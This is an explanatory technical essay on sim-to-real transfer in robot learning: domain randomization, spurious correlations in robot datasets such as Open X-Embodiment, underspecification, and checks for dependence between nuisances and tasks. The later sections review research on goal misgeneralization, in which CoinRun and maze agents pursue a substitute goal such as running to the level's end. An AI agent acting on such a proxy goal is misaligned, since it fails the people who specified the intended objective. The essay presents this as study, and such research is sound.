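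The proof begins with a simpler policy that explores, works out roughly which problem it faces, and then acts accordingly. Let C be this policy's largest gap in any of the M problems, so its gaps add up to at most MC. The randomized optimum has the best average return, so its gaps also add up to at most MC. No gap is negative, so each one, including the gap in reality, is at most MC.

When parameters such as friction vary continuously, the bound depends on how often training samples a simulator close to reality. Widening a parameter's range can make such samples rarer, which weakens the guarantee.

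The guarantee also requires that the robot can recover from its experiments, but a hand that has dropped its block can't pick it up again. Chen and colleagues show that the gap can grow in proportion to H when some states are impossible to leave or very hard to reach. In some of Andrychowicz and colleagues' trials, the hand dropped the block soon after the start, and they suggested that the policy might have had a wrong estimate of its environment.

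### A shared mechanism with unknown parameters

For visual nuisances, the causal view predicts an output that stays the same. For physics, the relevant part of causal theory is the idea of a stable mechanism. Let ξ stand for the physical parameters. The mechanism is p(s′ | s, a, ξ), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s, the action a and the parameters. Randomization replaces the distribution of ξ with one that the engineer chooses, q(ξ), and leaves the mechanism alone. If reality has the same mechanism, what the robot has observed so far tells it about ξ:

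p(ξ | history) ∝ q(ξ) × the product of p(s′ | s, a, ξ) over all steps so far.

In the block example, q gives each table a probability of one half. If a 6-newton push doesn't move the block, the probability of the rough table rises to 1. The push is also an intervention, but on the real world, and its result reveals the friction.

The answer then depends on whether the simulator and reality share a mechanism. The simulated hand of Andrychowicz and colleagues applied force directly to its joints and treated contacts as rigid, while the real hand had tendons and soft contacts. No setting of mass or friction turns one into the other. The team therefore added rough substitutes for what the simulator lacked, including slack in the motors, delays and small random forces on the block. When they trained without these substitutes, the real hand's median number of successes fell from 13 to 2, the same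 as when they trained without random physics.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) shows that an error in the mechanism can make a policy unsafe even when every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. In its example, a robot chooses once between two actions. Each action leads permanently to either state A, which brings a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1 at every later step, or state B, which brings neither. The robot should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total safety cost within a budget.

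| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of state A in every simulator | ½ + ε | ½ |
| Chance of state A in reality | ½ + 2ε | ½ + ε |

The budget allows a chance of ½ + ε. Randomized training leads to action 1, which has the higher reward and stays within the budget in every simulator. In reality it exceeds the budget, and only action 2 is safe. If ε is 0.05 and each later step counts for 10% less than the one before, the budget is 4.95 and the real cost of action 1 is 5.40. The excess shrinks with ε but never reaches zero. Randomization doesn't help because every simulator is wrong in the same direction. Memory can't help either, since no later action can change the result.

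As and colleagues found the same problem on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. Policies from ordinary randomized training met the safety limit in simulation but clearly broke it in reality. Their method increases the safety cost wherever simulators with different settings predict different outcomes, which steers the policy away from situations where the physics is uncertain. It kept both robots within the limit, and the car even performed its task better, because the ordinary policy drove fast and often overshot the target. So caution doesn't always reduce performance when the simulator is wrong.

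However, disagreement between simulators doesn't reveal every error. If their predictions contain no randomness and they all make the same mistake, the penalty for disagreement is zero. The safety guarantee therefore also assumes that the mismatch with reality is limited, and the engineer has to give the penalty enough weight to cover that mismatch.

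## Is variation enough if the nuisance stays correlated with the task?

Variation alone is not enough, because the argument from independence requires the simulator to draw each nuisance separately from the task. A training set can contain many lamps, viewpoints and backgrounds that are still correlated with the task. If every task has its own viewpoint, a policy can identify the task from the viewpoint. Adding more tasks, each with its own viewpoint, increases variety but doesn't weaken this link.

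Large robot datasets often have this problem because of how researchers assemble them. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) combines more than a million recorded episodes from separately collected sub-datasets, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that only 165 of OXE's 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently performed a different task, picking up a Coke can, which occurs in only one sub-dataset.

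### Measuring the link

Xing and colleagues divide the factors behind an observation into task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the object's position, and task-irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint. They measure the link between the two with normalized mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

I is mutual information and H is entropy, both in bits. A variable with 2 equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, one with 4 has 2 bits, and one with 16 has 4 bits. Ī is 0 when u and v are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

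Now suppose a dataset consists of two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common. Within each one, u and v are independent. Proposition 3.1 of the paper states that

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

C is the total entropy within the sub-datasets, a measure of their internal diversity. In the proof, the viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, which is 1 bit of information, and nothing else about the task. I(u, v) therefore stays at 1 bit however diverse the sub-datasets are. More diversity increases the entropies in the denominator, so that bit becomes a smaller share of the total.

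The table works out three cases. The last column shows how often a policy could choose the right task from the viewpoint alone.

| Tasks in each sub-dataset | Viewpoints in each sub-dataset | C | Ī | Right task from viewpoint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 0.33 | 100% |

With C = 0, the policy never needs the instruction. With four tasks and four viewpoints per sub-dataset, the viewpoint still rules out half of the eight tasks, but the policy has to use the instruction to choose among the other four. The last row has the same Ī, yet the viewpoint again determines the task. Ī is therefore an imperfect measure of how useful a shortcut is, because varying the nuisance alone can lower it without making the shortcut less accurate.

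### When more viewpoints help and when they hurt

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on ten LIBERO tasks in which a simulated arm puts a bowl on a red plate, with the bowl starting in a different place in each task. They trained policies on two sub-datasets, each of which paired one set of bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and then swapped the angles. Human assessors scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly performed the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 otherwise. The average score is the "shortcut degree".

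The experiments covered three models. Diffusion Policy works from images and receives no instructions. MiniVLA is a VLA model with fewer than a billion parameters, trained from scratch. π0 is a VLA model pretrained on large robot datasets and then fine-tuned. All three relied on the shortcut in some settings, so pretraining did not prevent it. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset and moving the two ranges closer together each reduced shortcuts in all three models. Success with swapped angles rose from zero, but only after the policies stopped taking the shortcut. Increasing the number of bowl positions per sub-dataset helped the two VLA models but not Diffusion Policy, probably because it had no instruction to use in place of the viewpoint.

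Xing and colleagues use a linear model to explain the effect of distance. Proposition 3.1 doesn't explain it, since two viewpoints identify their sub-datasets equally well whether they are 10 or 80 degrees apart. In the linear model, the gradient for a feature at the start of training is proportional to the feature's covariance with the target. Doubling the distance between the two viewpoints roughly doubles that covariance, so the model learns the viewpoint sooner. Distance may also explain part of the benefit of wider ranges, because the centres of the ranges stayed fixed and widening them narrowed the gap between the ranges.

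In another experiment, more variety made MiniVLA worse. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, and success on the same swapped tests fell to zero. If five of the ten tasks share each of two viewpoints, a policy that uses only the viewpoint can choose the right task 20% of the time, and Ī is 0.46. With one viewpoint per task, that policy can always choose correctly, and Ī is 1.

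This result counts against the coverage explanation if coverage means only a wide variety of images. A more careful version would count combinations of task and viewpoint. By that count, coverage had not improved, because each task still appeared from only one viewpoint.

Some OXE sub-datasets contain similar correlations between nuisance and task. In one from Berkeley, the background changed over time as people moved around the laboratory, and the tasks changed over the same period. In the Language Table sub-dataset, however, the lighting changed occasionally and independently of the tasks, so it created no shortcut.

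### Repairing a dataset

For a test on a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two objects, each with its own instruction and filmed by a different camera. They then tried two fixes. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The second used an image-generation model, ZeroNVS, to show each original scene from the other camera's viewpoint.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with swapped viewpoints |
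|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Both repairs helped considerably, though the experiment was small and the difference between them could be due to chance.

Adding the third object did not make viewpoint and task independent, because each of the first two objects still appeared from only one side. If all three objects are equally common, viewpoint and task still share two-thirds of a bit of information. A proof in *APT* (2026) helps explain why the repair could still work. The best policy that ignores instructions has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses them, where ε is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the image. With two objects and one viewpoint each, ε is zero, so a policy can ignore the instruction without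 increasing its training loss. The third object raises ε to 0.92 bits if nothing else in the image reveals the task. The policy now has to read instructions to tell the third object from the others, and it can use the same ability to tell the first two apart.

The synthetic viewpoints should have removed the link between viewpoint and task, since every task then appeared from both sides. Some shortcuts remained, possibly because every real image from the left still showed the first task, while every generated image from the left showed the second. A network that can recognize generated images could still infer the task from the viewpoint, and the test images were all real.

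### Partial correlations

Combining two sub-datasets can create a spurious correlation even when both contain exactly the same tasks and backgrounds. Suppose two laboratories each choose the background independently of the task. The first performs task A in 90% of its episodes and task B in the rest, and uses a white background in 90%. The second performs task A in 10% of its episodes and uses a white background in 10%. If the pooled data contains equally many episodes from each, 82% of the episodes with a white background show task A, and Ī is 0.32.

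This example contradicts Xing and colleagues' second proposition, which gives an upper limit of zero for Ī when the sub-datasets overlap completely. Their proof holds only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. An engineer who combines datasets therefore has to match how often each value occurs as well as which values occur.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports an experiment in which a real robot failed because of this kind of partial correlation. The robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour. In the tests, the background was always white, the colour associated with horizontal pulling. The policy succeeded in only 44% of trials, and it often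 failed because it pulled horizontally and the upper book fell.

Agia's method, CUPID, estimates how each demonstration influenced the policy's actions in successful and failed trials, then removes harmful demonstrations or selects helpful ones. It identified demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background as a cause of failure, and a policy trained on the reselected data succeeded in 84% of trials. Each rate comes from 25 trials, but a 40-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

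A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful trials from those in failed ones. It attributed the failure to the stacked book instead of the background. The background was white in every trial, so the classifier could not use it to tell success from failure, whereas the stacked book was present when the robot made this mistake. Comparing trials can reveal a shortcut only if the engineer varies the suspected cue between them.

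### Does every correlation produce a shortcut?

Models trained on the same correlated data can behave very differently. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several VLA models on two LIBERO tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA performed the wrong task in 99% to 100% of trials. SmolVLA, a smaller model, never performed the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10% of trials. In the similar DILL test, plain imitation usually led to performing the wrong task.

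In a second simulator, Gerigk and colleagues paired brown backgrounds with placing a block on the left and white backgrounds with placing it on the right. SmolVLA again avoided the shortcut, but a version without its pretraining on robot actions used it every time. So correlated data make a shortcut possible, but the model and its earlier training influence whether the model learns it.

On a real robot, shortcuts became more common when a second cue also matched the task in training. A variant of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model took the shortcut in 17.5% of trials when only the cup's colour had matched the task, and in all trials when the background had matched as well.

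Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem without changing the data. They trained a classifier to identify the task from the visual features, while training the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail. This reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to zero and raised its success rate with swapped viewpoints from zero to 48%. The method was less reliable for π0.5, whose shortcut rate was still about 90% in one of three training runs.

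If two features always occur together, the data can't determine which one a policy learns to follow. *Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye et al., 2026) demonstrated this with features that both matter to the task. In one example, a model trained on blue stars and red cups is told to grasp a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup are present. In tests of this kind, π0.5 followed the colour in about 79% of the trials where it clearly followed either colour or object type. Colour was the most influential feature, or tied for first, in all six models.

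A correlation between two nuisances is less dangerous than a correlation between a nuisance and the task. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared ways of choosing training combinations in a simulator. In a "diagonal" design for two factors with ten values each, every value appears in only one combination, so each table texture might always occur with the same camera position. Policies trained this way generally did nearly as well as policies trained on all 100 combinations. For pairs of nuisances, this is consistent with the causal view, since neither nuisance predicts the right action. But some pairs included the object's position, which does predict it, and the generally good results suggest that a policy can sometimes learn to follow a clearly visible object even when its position is correlated with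 a nuisance.

With five factors, the diagonal design no longer clearly beat random sampling. Only a "stair" design did. It changes one factor at a time while keeping the others at their latest values, so it covers more varied combinations.

### How a randomizer can create correlations

A simulator makes independent sampling easy but doesn't guarantee it. Tobin and colleagues drew the texture of every object uniformly at random, so colour gave their network no information about which object was the target. Four common features of randomization software can undermine this independence.

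*Spawning Multiple Assets*, a guide for the widely used robot simulator Isaac Lab, contains a script that places a cone, a cube or a sphere in each parallel copy of a scene. The initial settings make every cone green, every cube red and every sphere blue. A separate function then recolours the objects at random. Without this step, colour would be perfectly correlated with shape.

The software can also assign objects in a fixed order. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sim.spawners.wrappers.wrappers_cfg* describes a setting that does this when random choice is off, though it is now deprecated in favour of a scene-wide setting. If a simulator cycled through lists of four mugs and four tablecloths in step, each mug would always appear on the same cloth. With four mugs and six cloths, mug and cloth would still share 1 bit of information, because odd-numbered mugs would always appear on odd-numbered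 cloths. With four mugs and five cloths, all 20 combinations would occur equally often.

Even random assignment leaves chance correlations if it happens only once. In the guide's script, resetting a scene moves its object but doesn't replace it, so there are only as many independent draws as parallel scenes, however many episodes each scene runs. Two unrelated settings typically have a chance correlation of about 0.25 across 16 scenes and 0.02 across 2,048.

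The choice of distractor objects can depend on the task. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) excludes distractors that resemble the target in appearance or meaning, so that the instruction is unambiguous. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) describes simulated tests that leave out the distractor Coke can when the task is to pick up a can, and include each other distractor with 50% probability.

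Such rules are reasonable, but in training they can make the visible objects a clue to the task. Suppose a robot learns to pick up either a can or a lemon, and the other object is present in half of the scenes. In the other half, only the target is present, so the robot doesn't need the instruction. Including both objects in every scene removes the clue.

A simulator may draw every setting independently but still introduce correlations by discarding scenes that don't work. Suppose a target and a distractor are each placed at random on one of four squares on a table. If the simulator rejects scenes where they overlap, the distractor's square rules out one position for the target, so the two positions share 0.42 bits of information. Acceptance is a collider because it depends on both positions.

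This correlation is harmless, because real objects can't overlap either. Other correlations may exist only in the simulator. RoboTwin tries to place ten distractors but, as *FAVR* (2026) notes, may place fewer if it can't find room. If bulky targets leave less room, the amount of clutter becomes a clue to the target that may not hold in a real kitchen.

Some training curricula choose harder scenes more often as the agent improves. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains too often on icy roads. Because ice is hard to see, the car learns to expect it and drives slowly even in good weather.

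This changes how common ice is without necessarily linking it to a nuisance. But selecting whole scenes by difficulty may link ice to darkness if icy roads are hardest at night. Suppose ice and darkness are independent and each occurs half of the time. If the curriculum selects icy nights three times as often as each of the other three combinations, the probability of ice rises to 75% at night but stays at 50% by day.

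Jiang and colleagues show that if a curriculum still covers every real possibility, changing how often each one appears alters the best policy only when the agent can't determine the relevant settings from what it has observed. The simplest remedy is to draw those settings from their real distribution, but then the curriculum can't provide extra practice on rare conditions such as ice. Their method, SAMPLR, keeps the extra practice but calculates rewards and next states using the real probability of ice, given what the agent has observed.

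### Checking for dependence

Engineers can check for these correlations before training a policy:

1. Record the nuisance settings and task variables of every episode that training will use, after any rejections and in the proportions set by the curriculum.
2. Train a small classifier to predict each task variable, such as the instruction or the target's position, from all the nuisance settings together. Measure its accuracy on episodes it has not seen.
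3. Shuffle the task variables across episodes and repeat the test many times. If the original accuracy is higher than nearly all the shuffled results, the nuisances contain information about the task.

Using all the settings together matters because a combination can predict the task even when no single setting does. For example, the task might be A whenever the lamp and table have the same colour and B whenever their colours differ. Knowing both colours would then determine the task, even though neither colour alone would predict it.

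Shuffling estimates how much mutual information would appear by chance. With ten backgrounds, ten tasks and 500 episodes, the estimate is typically about 0.12 bits even when the simulator draws backgrounds and tasks independently. If each parallel scene keeps the same objects throughout training, the engineer should shuffle whole scenes instead of episodes and test the classifier on scenes it has not seen.

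The check covers only the settings that someone recorded. To look for unrecorded ones, an engineer can hide the task-relevant objects in the images and train a classifier to predict the task from what remains. Neither method can detect a factor that never varied, because a constant has no mutual information with anything. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was at the end of every training level.

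## What does the view imply about features that were never varied?

The causal view gives no reason to expect a policy to ignore a feature that never varied. A policy that ignores the feature and a policy that depends on it can do equally well in the simulator, and the difference appears only when the feature changes.

Some features are constant throughout training, like a wall that is white in every episode. Others vary only together with the target, like the end of the level in CoinRun. In both cases, something other than the data determines which policy the engineer gets.

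### A constant feature

In the earlier linear example, a model predicts an object's position Y from a blurry outline X1 and the direction of the light N. Suppose the simulator has only one lamp, so N always has the same value n₀. The model predicts

aX1 + wN + c,

where c is a constant called the intercept. The best a is still 1/2, and the other two terms have to cancel out, so wn₀ + c = 0. For any weight w, the intercept c = −wn₀ achieves this. A model with w = 0 and a model with w = 100 therefore make identical predictions in training, and both have an error of 0.50.

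If the real lamp differs from the simulated one by δ, every prediction shifts by wδ, and the error becomes

0.50 + w²δ².

With w = 0.3 and δ = 2, the error rises to 0.86, while the error of the model with w = 0 stays at 0.50. More episodes under the same lamp wouldn't distinguish the two models, because both fit those episodes equally well.

Randomizing the lamps would help. If the simulator draws N independently with variance σ², the training error is at least 0.50 + w²σ², which is lowest at w = 0. In theory, any variance above zero is enough to drive w to 0. But if the variance is only 0.01, reducing w from 0.3 to 0 lowers the error by just 0.0009, and a real training run may stop before w reaches 0.

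When N is constant, w depends on details of training that have nothing to do with lamps. For example, engineers often subtract the average from each input, which turns a constant input into zero. The weight w then has no effect on the training predictions, so it stays at its random starting value.

Without this subtraction, w can move away from zero even if every weight starts there. Suppose N is always 1 and the average position is 1.2 instead of 0, so the best model has to add a constant of 0.6. N acts like a second intercept, so gradient descent, the usual training method, changes w and c by the same amount at every step, and both end at 0.3. If the engineer penalizes large weights but exempts the intercept, as is common, w goes to zero instead.

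Pretraining can also determine w. A network pretrained on photographs taken under many kinds of lighting may start with w near zero, and fine-tuning under one lamp may leave it there. If the photographs contained a spurious correlation with the light, the network may keep that shortcut.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in general terms. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Some of these predictors may work in a new setting while others fail.

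D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the best predictor for the training data is wrong for the new setting. The laboratory with a morning shift is a case of the second kind, because every training run with enough data gave the light a weight of 0.67. Training with a single lamp is underspecified, because different runs can give the light different weights. They connect underspecification to a lack of "positivity", the condition in causal inference that every relevant combination of values has some chance of occurring. Domain randomization provides positivity for the settings it varies independently, within the chosen ranges.

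D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days. Early case numbers determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, which is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. The early curves are almost the same, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 5% in the second. They found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

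The same thing happens in large networks. The table covers 50 image classifiers that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training, and 30 fine-tuning runs of a larger pretrained model. It gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test images | 50 classifiers trained from scratch | 30 fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model |
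|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

Pretraining made the models much more accurate on altered images, but some differences between runs remained. Accuracy on ordinary images also poorly predicted accuracy on altered ones. So an engineer who trains several policies and keeps the one with the best simulator score may not get the one that transfers best.

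A medical example is closer to sim-to-real transfer. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect a diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point of fine-tuning. Their results varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the classifiers had almost equally well-calibrated confidence scores on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

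### A feature that always accompanies the target

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal.

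The training levels varied in many respects. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original version of the game draws from 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground and 9 moving obstacles. But changing the background doesn't move the coin away from the end of the level, so the rules "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every training level.

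Within the same agent, the actor, which chooses actions, learned a different rule from the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic still gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

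CoinRun agents behaved this way across several random seeds, so underspecification doesn't always show up as disagreement between training runs. If the learning algorithm strongly favours one rule, every run can learn the same wrong one. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour rules that are simpler to learn than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback. Running right is probably simpler to learn than finding the coin.

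In another experiment, they trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to investigate this preference. Most agents again chose a yellow gem over a red line. But when choosing between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed.

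The explanation is that computers store images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green channel. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line through the green channel will also go to a green line, which looks to an observer like a preference for shape. Differences in how strongly agents preferred green lines to red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line, so the choice of channel explains much but not all of the behaviour.

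This complicates the causal view in practice, because an engineer might list colour and shape as the features to separate when the network has learned a rule about one colour channel. The maze objects had unusually pure colours, though, so the effect may be weaker in real images.

### Why a few exceptions can be enough

In the linear example, randomizing the light in half of the samples did not remove the shortcut. But in CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it.

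Let K be the coin's position and E the end of the level. Suppose the agent heads for the point uK + vE, where u + v = 1. If K = E in every training level, every choice of u and v works perfectly. Now move the coin in a share p of the levels, and let D² be the average squared distance between the coin and the end in those levels. The average squared error becomes

p·v²·D².

For any p above zero, this is lowest at v = 0, so the ideal agent follows the coin and ignores the end.

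In CoinRun, the coin's position is all the agent needs, so following the coin doesn't hurt performance on ordinary levels. In the linear example, the outline was blurry, so using the light improved predictions wherever the correlation held but worsened them on the randomized samples. The least-squares fit balanced the two effects. Randomizing the light in 2% of the samples would have reduced its weight only from 0.67 to 0.64. A similar conflict would arise in CoinRun if the coin were hard to see.

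A small p still gives a weak training signal. If v = 0.5 and D² = 1, moving the coin in 2% of levels (p = 0.02) produces a training error of only 0.005. The error after training is 0.25 if the coin is away from the end in every level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a related result about domain randomization. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If at most a fraction ε of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, that policy may pursue the substitute in every level. For example, always running to the end lowers the average return by at most 0.02 if the coin has moved in 2% of levels. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, and the CoinRun agents did considerably better than this worst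 case.

The exceptions don't always have to cover the whole range. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of the level, and these agents also collected coins placed anywhere else. The coverage explanation doesn't predict this, since training never included a coin in the middle of a level. The causal view fits better, because varying the coin's position even within this range broke its fixed relation to the end of the level.

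A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that breaking the relation isn't always enough. Agents had to reach a piece of cheese, and when the cheese was always in the upper right corner, they learned to go to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a clue until the region was quite large.

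In the formula, a small region makes p large but keeps D small. An agent that heads for the corner is never far from the cheese and can find it with a short detour. In CoinRun, even a small displacement can leave the agent with no reward, because it may jump over the coin and stay at the end of the level. This plausibly explains the difference, though neither experiment tested it.

### When the right action depends on the constant

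In the cases so far, the policy should ignore the feature that never varied. If that feature is instead a context variable, the policy should respond to it, and training under only one value may not teach it how.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. During training, it learned to follow a partner that always visited them in the correct order. The partner's presence varied, because it could drop out during an episode. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far worse than random behaviour, even though it could observe the penalties. More variety in the partner's presence would not have taught the agent to check whether the partner was reliable.

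In another of their experiments, agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps. The number of monsters was nearly constant in the 25-step episodes because they were short, not because anyone had fixed it, so a list of the simulator's random settings would not have revealed the problem.

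### Does robustness spread to unvaried factors?

Training on one kind of variation sometimes makes a policy robust to another. In 2019, Lee and colleagues tested this on CoinRun by training agents on a single level with one background, then changing only the background. During training, they passed most images through a small random filter that altered colours and textures throughout the image, and they redrew the filter at every training step.

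| Method | Success on new backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.6% |
| Colour jitter | 43.1% |
| Random filter | 76.7% |
| Random filter and a penalty for changed features | 78.1% |

The game's background never varied in training, yet the agents trained with the random filter performed much better on new backgrounds. The filter had varied many of the same image features that a new background changes. A factor can therefore be constant in the simulator but vary in the images the network receives.

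The filter also helped with a feature that always accompanied the target. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 40.3% with ordinary training, worse than guessing, and 84.4% with the filter. Colour jitter, which also changes brightness, reached only 43.5%. Using the filter did not require knowing that brightness was the problem. But it changes only appearance, so it would not have separated the coin from the end of the level.

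A real-robot test of DILL, the method that trains separate encoders for task and visual conditions, also suggests that robustness to some visual changes can extend to others. Kim and colleagues tested policies with cast shadows, moving backgrounds and foreground clutter, none of which they had used to train the encoders.

| Test | Plain imitation | DILL |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 84.1% | 88.9% |
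| Kinds of change used to train the encoders | 48.3% | 83.8% |
| New kinds of change | 64.0% | 82.0% |

DILL's advantage on the new kinds of change was 18 percentage points, about half its advantage on the familiar kinds. Some of the new changes resembled familiar ones, since the encoders had trained on altered backgrounds, though not moving ones. The plain model also wasn't pretrained on DILL's altered recordings, so the advantage may come partly from the extra data. When the wording of the instructions changed, DILL almost always failed in simulation.

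There is also evidence that robustness doesn't spread from features that were varied in training to those that weren't. Among the 50 image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues, those that did well on one kind of altered image were not clearly more likely to do well on another, so robustness was not a single quality that some networks had more of than others. In the real-robot trials of Jin and colleagues, training with distractor objects made almost no difference to success unless distractors were on the table.

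Generalization can succeed for some new values of a factor and fail for others. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about simple sums. Each sum had exactly two unknown variables, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. It did this correctly for sums with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" The examples fit both "ask about each unknown" and "always ask at least one question", and only a sum without unknowns could distinguish the two rules.

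These results give some reason to expect spread between factors that alter an image in similar ways, but little reason to expect it between a visual factor and a non-visual one. Kim and colleagues name several non-visual factors that their method doesn't address, including the robot's starting position, the layout of the objects, how often each task occurs and the demonstrator's style.

### How can engineers find the factors they missed?

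The simplest method is to change one factor at a time and test the trained policy. Kim and colleagues did this with LIBERO-Plus to compare several existing VLA models, each restricted to a single external camera. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Unchanged scenes | New cameras | New lighting | New backgrounds | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |
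| UniVLA | 95.5 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 2.2 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 12.8 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 |

OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA performed almost equally well on unchanged scenes, but their success rates differed by 29 percentage points under sensor noise. The results also show that the camera is a good place for an engineer to start, since all four models nearly always failed with a new one.

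For a nuisance variable, an engineer can test for counterfactual invariance without measuring success. In the linear example, the outputs under two lamps differ by wδ, which reveals w even though the training data contained no information about it.

This method can't detect a factor that nobody thought to change. It can also miss a shortcut if the policy has a substitute for it. Suppose a robot stops at the right place if it sees either a red mat or a particular lamp. Removing only one has no effect because the robot can still use the other. The robot fails only when both are gone, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of factors.

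A program can search for the difficult settings instead. The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend looks for levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. If an agent ignores the coin, its regret is high on levels where the coin has moved, so the search selects those levels for further training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy is trained to keep its worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, its average return will also be within ε of the best under any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained with domain randomization, but sometimes still did.

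The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know the substitute goal in advance, but the simulator must be able to produce levels that reveal it, and the reward must be correct on those levels. If the program always puts the coin at the end, no search through its levels will find one with the coin elsewhere.

Engineers can also use a simulator before training to choose the policy's inputs. CREST, a method in *Causal Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Lee, 2024), uses the simulator for causal reasoning to select the variables relevant to a control policy. If wall colour is not selected, the policy can't depend on it. This removes the free weight w, so training doesn't have to set it to zero.

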